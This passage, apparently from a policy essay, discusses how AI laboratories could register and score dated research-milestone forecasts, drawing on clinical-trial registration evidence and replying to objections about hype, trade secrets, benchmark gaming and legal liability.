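Even under this rule, a system that can complete only 40% of such projects would pass by luck about 24% of the time, because 20 projects are a small sample. With 50 projects and a pass mark of 25, it would pass about 10% of the time, but the grader would have 30 more projects to judge. OpenAI and the grader would have to decide how much extra grading the added certainty is worth.

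The same form could include checkpoints for 2027. The agents' unaided success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October, or about three percentage points a month. At that pace, it would reach about 70% in September 2027. That would be a poor checkpoint, because outsiders could predict it by extending the trend. A better one would be an agent completing a project of several weeks without help. Many outsiders would doubt that, so both OpenAI and its critics would learn something whether or not it happened.

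### What funders, regulators and the public need

Kolt and Brass argue in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that laboratories could improve visibility into new risks by reporting safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. These groups make different decisions, so they don't all need the same disclosure. Sarma and colleagues list questions researchers would have to settle before laboratories could report this way, including the smallest useful set of indicators, how far to aggregate them, and how laboratories can send regular updates without revealing proprietary details.

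**Funders** decide whether and when to pay, so they need the conditions, costs and checkpoints, especially if they release money in stages. In 2006, for example, NASA's commercial cargo programme agreed to pay Rocketplane Kistler up to $207 million as it passed a list of milestones, which included raising private money. The company failed to raise enough, and NASA ended the agreement in 2007 after paying about $32 million. Staged payments limited NASA's loss, partly because NASA judged the milestones itself.

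Payments tied to milestones also give a laboratory a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a funder will pay $100 million when a laboratory reaches a milestone. If the laboratory believes it has a 40% chance, the expected payment is $40 million. By claiming 80%, it can persuade the funder to reserve $80 million and perhaps turn down other projects. A funder should therefore get an outside forecast before agreeing the terms, and an independent grader should decide whether to release the money. Under OpenAI's former agreement with Microsoft, a panel would similarly have verified AGI.

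Regulators need the items that a company will least want to publish, such as results from unreleased models, plans for computing power and the staff poll. They need them early enough to prepare for a milestone before it happens. The European code of practice already asks for confidential estimates of when models will reach higher tiers of risk. A similar report on research milestones could stay confidential until the forecast date, then be published so that outsiders can score the forecasts.

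A laboratory that doesn't trust a regulator to keep a secret could instead seal its forecast by publishing a *cryptographic hash* of the document, a short code that anyone can calculate from a file and that changes if someone alters the file. Once the forecast date passed, the laboratory would release the document, and anyone could check it against the hash. The laboratory would also have to say how many forecasts it had sealed, because otherwise it could reveal only the successful ones.

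The weakness of confidential reporting is that outsiders cannot compare what a company told the regulator with what its staff believed. Legal protection for whistleblowers, which Ball and Kokotajlo proposed, is most useful when reports are confidential. It would let an engineer who knows that the internal estimate was two years earlier than the reported one say so without losing their job.

**The public** needs less detail but still needs the milestone, the rule, the probability and the log. Ball and Kokotajlo suggested that the federal AI Safety Institute, which has since become CAISI, could announce a new capability without naming the company. This would give the company some protection, but readers would probably guess its name because only a few laboratories could have achieved most such capabilities. Anonymity would also make a public log impossible, because nobody can track an unnamed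 forecaster's record.

### What happened when medicine required it

For about twenty years, medical researchers have stated in advance which outcomes they will measure, so there is evidence on whether this helps. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish new clinical trials unless the researchers had registered them before enrolling the first patient. A registration names the main outcome and the planned completion date. If the researchers change it, the US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, keeps the old versions public.

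Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015) compared large American trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers were registering trials in advance, only two (8%) did. About half of the later trials found a benefit on some other measure of heart health, which the researchers could have presented as the main outcome if they had not registered the trial in advance.

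The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, and heart patients in the later trials were getting better ordinary care, which left new drugs less room to help. Still, a fall from 57% to 8% is very large, and Kaplan and Irvin found no similar link with industry sponsorship or the use of placebos.

AI laboratories have also been free to redefine their goals. OpenAI's final definition of the research intern left out the large speed-up of research that Pachocki had originally described, and OpenAI never had to explain the omission. A registry would have shown the October 2025 wording alongside the final one.

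Registration has worked less well where nobody enforces it:

- Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked 67 trials in five leading journals. Only nine had reported their outcomes as planned. On average, the others and those nine together reported 58% of the outcomes they had specified, and added about five new ones per trial without saying so.
- Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, studied 4,209 trials that legally had to post their results. Only 41% did so within the one-year limit, and 64% had done so at all.

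Goldacre's group could find the discrepancies only because the registrations existed. Registration makes cheating detectable, but only if somebody checks, so a laboratory's disclosures would need a similar group of checkers.

Registration also did little to reduce optimism about timing. In the study of trial leaders' forecasts by Jonathan Kimmelman's group at McGill, every trial had a public planned date, but only 13% finished collecting their main data on time. Stating a date in advance makes the error measurable but does not make the forecaster more accurate. Publishing dated goals probably won't make AI laboratories more accurate either, at least until they have been scored often enough to learn from it.

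### Objections and replies

**Published dates may fuel a race or hype.** Sarma and colleagues describe how a forecast can change what it predicts, because optimistic forecasts bring in money and talent that speed up the work. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies planned around it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". If OpenAI publishes a 70% chance of an automated researcher by March 2028, a rival might hurry to build one first.

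OpenAI argues the opposite in its June blueprint, saying that a lack of shared measurements and transparency could intensify competition. A company that cannot see a rival's progress may assume the worst and cut corners. Both effects are plausible, though nobody appears to have measured either. But the two sides are mostly arguing about different disclosures. OpenAI has already published the date, and adding a probability, conditions and a list of unsolved problems would probably make it less exciting. The objection is more convincing for a laboratory that has never named a date. For that laboratory, a confidential report would do less harm than a public one.

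A company that publishes its misses will look worse than a rival that publishes nothing. Sarma and colleagues therefore expect individual laboratories to be reluctant to publish theirs, and suggest joint voluntary commitments or agreements that governments help to arrange.

**Disclosure may reveal trade secrets.** Most of the ten items do not describe methods. Ball and Kokotajlo's rule was that a laboratory should share that it has reached a capability but not how, and the same rule works for forecasts. The exceptions are computing plans and detailed checkpoints, which could reveal to a rival where a laboratory is putting its resources. American law on medical devices offers a partial solution. It keeps the registration of some trials of unapproved devices out of public view until the regulator clears the device. An AI laboratory could similarly register a sensitive checkpoint in private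 and publish it once the checkpoint has passed.

**Laboratories may game the measures they have to report.** Gaming or leaked test questions have already distorted some measures. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4, given questions from the MMLU benchmark with one answer option hidden, guessed the hidden option 57% of the time, which suggests the questions may have been in its training data. But people can also overestimate the risk of gaming. According to Epoch AI, some respondents to the AI Digest survey expected fast progress on SWE-bench Verified because laboratories optimise their models for it. The median forecast turned out too high.

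The usual defences are to use several measures, keep test problems secret and replace them often. Letting the outside grader choose the projects, as in the invented rule above, combines the last two. A laboratory could also game its forecasts by stating low probabilities and then celebrating when it beats them. Brier scores discourage this because understating a probability worsens the score as much, on average, as overstating it by the same amount. The penalty works only if people take the score seriously, and a company may care more about the headline.

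**The company may be sued.** An investor could claim that a missed forecast was misleading. This objection is stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic, because the US safe harbour for forecasts covers only companies that report regularly to the SEC, and OpenAI has not yet listed its shares. Congress could extend similar protection to research forecasts. OpenAI's blueprint opposes blanket safe harbours from responsibility for severe harm, but an exemption for sincere forecasts that failed would be much narrower.

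Lawyers would like the staff poll least of these items, because it could be evidence against a company whose official date was earlier than its researchers expected. But under the Omnicare ruling a company can already be liable for leaving such facts out of a registration statement, so hiding the poll could be riskier than publishing it. Other items would help the company's defence. A listed company can qualify for the safe harbour by attaching meaningful warnings to its forecast, and a specific list of conditions and unsolved problems could serve as those warnings.
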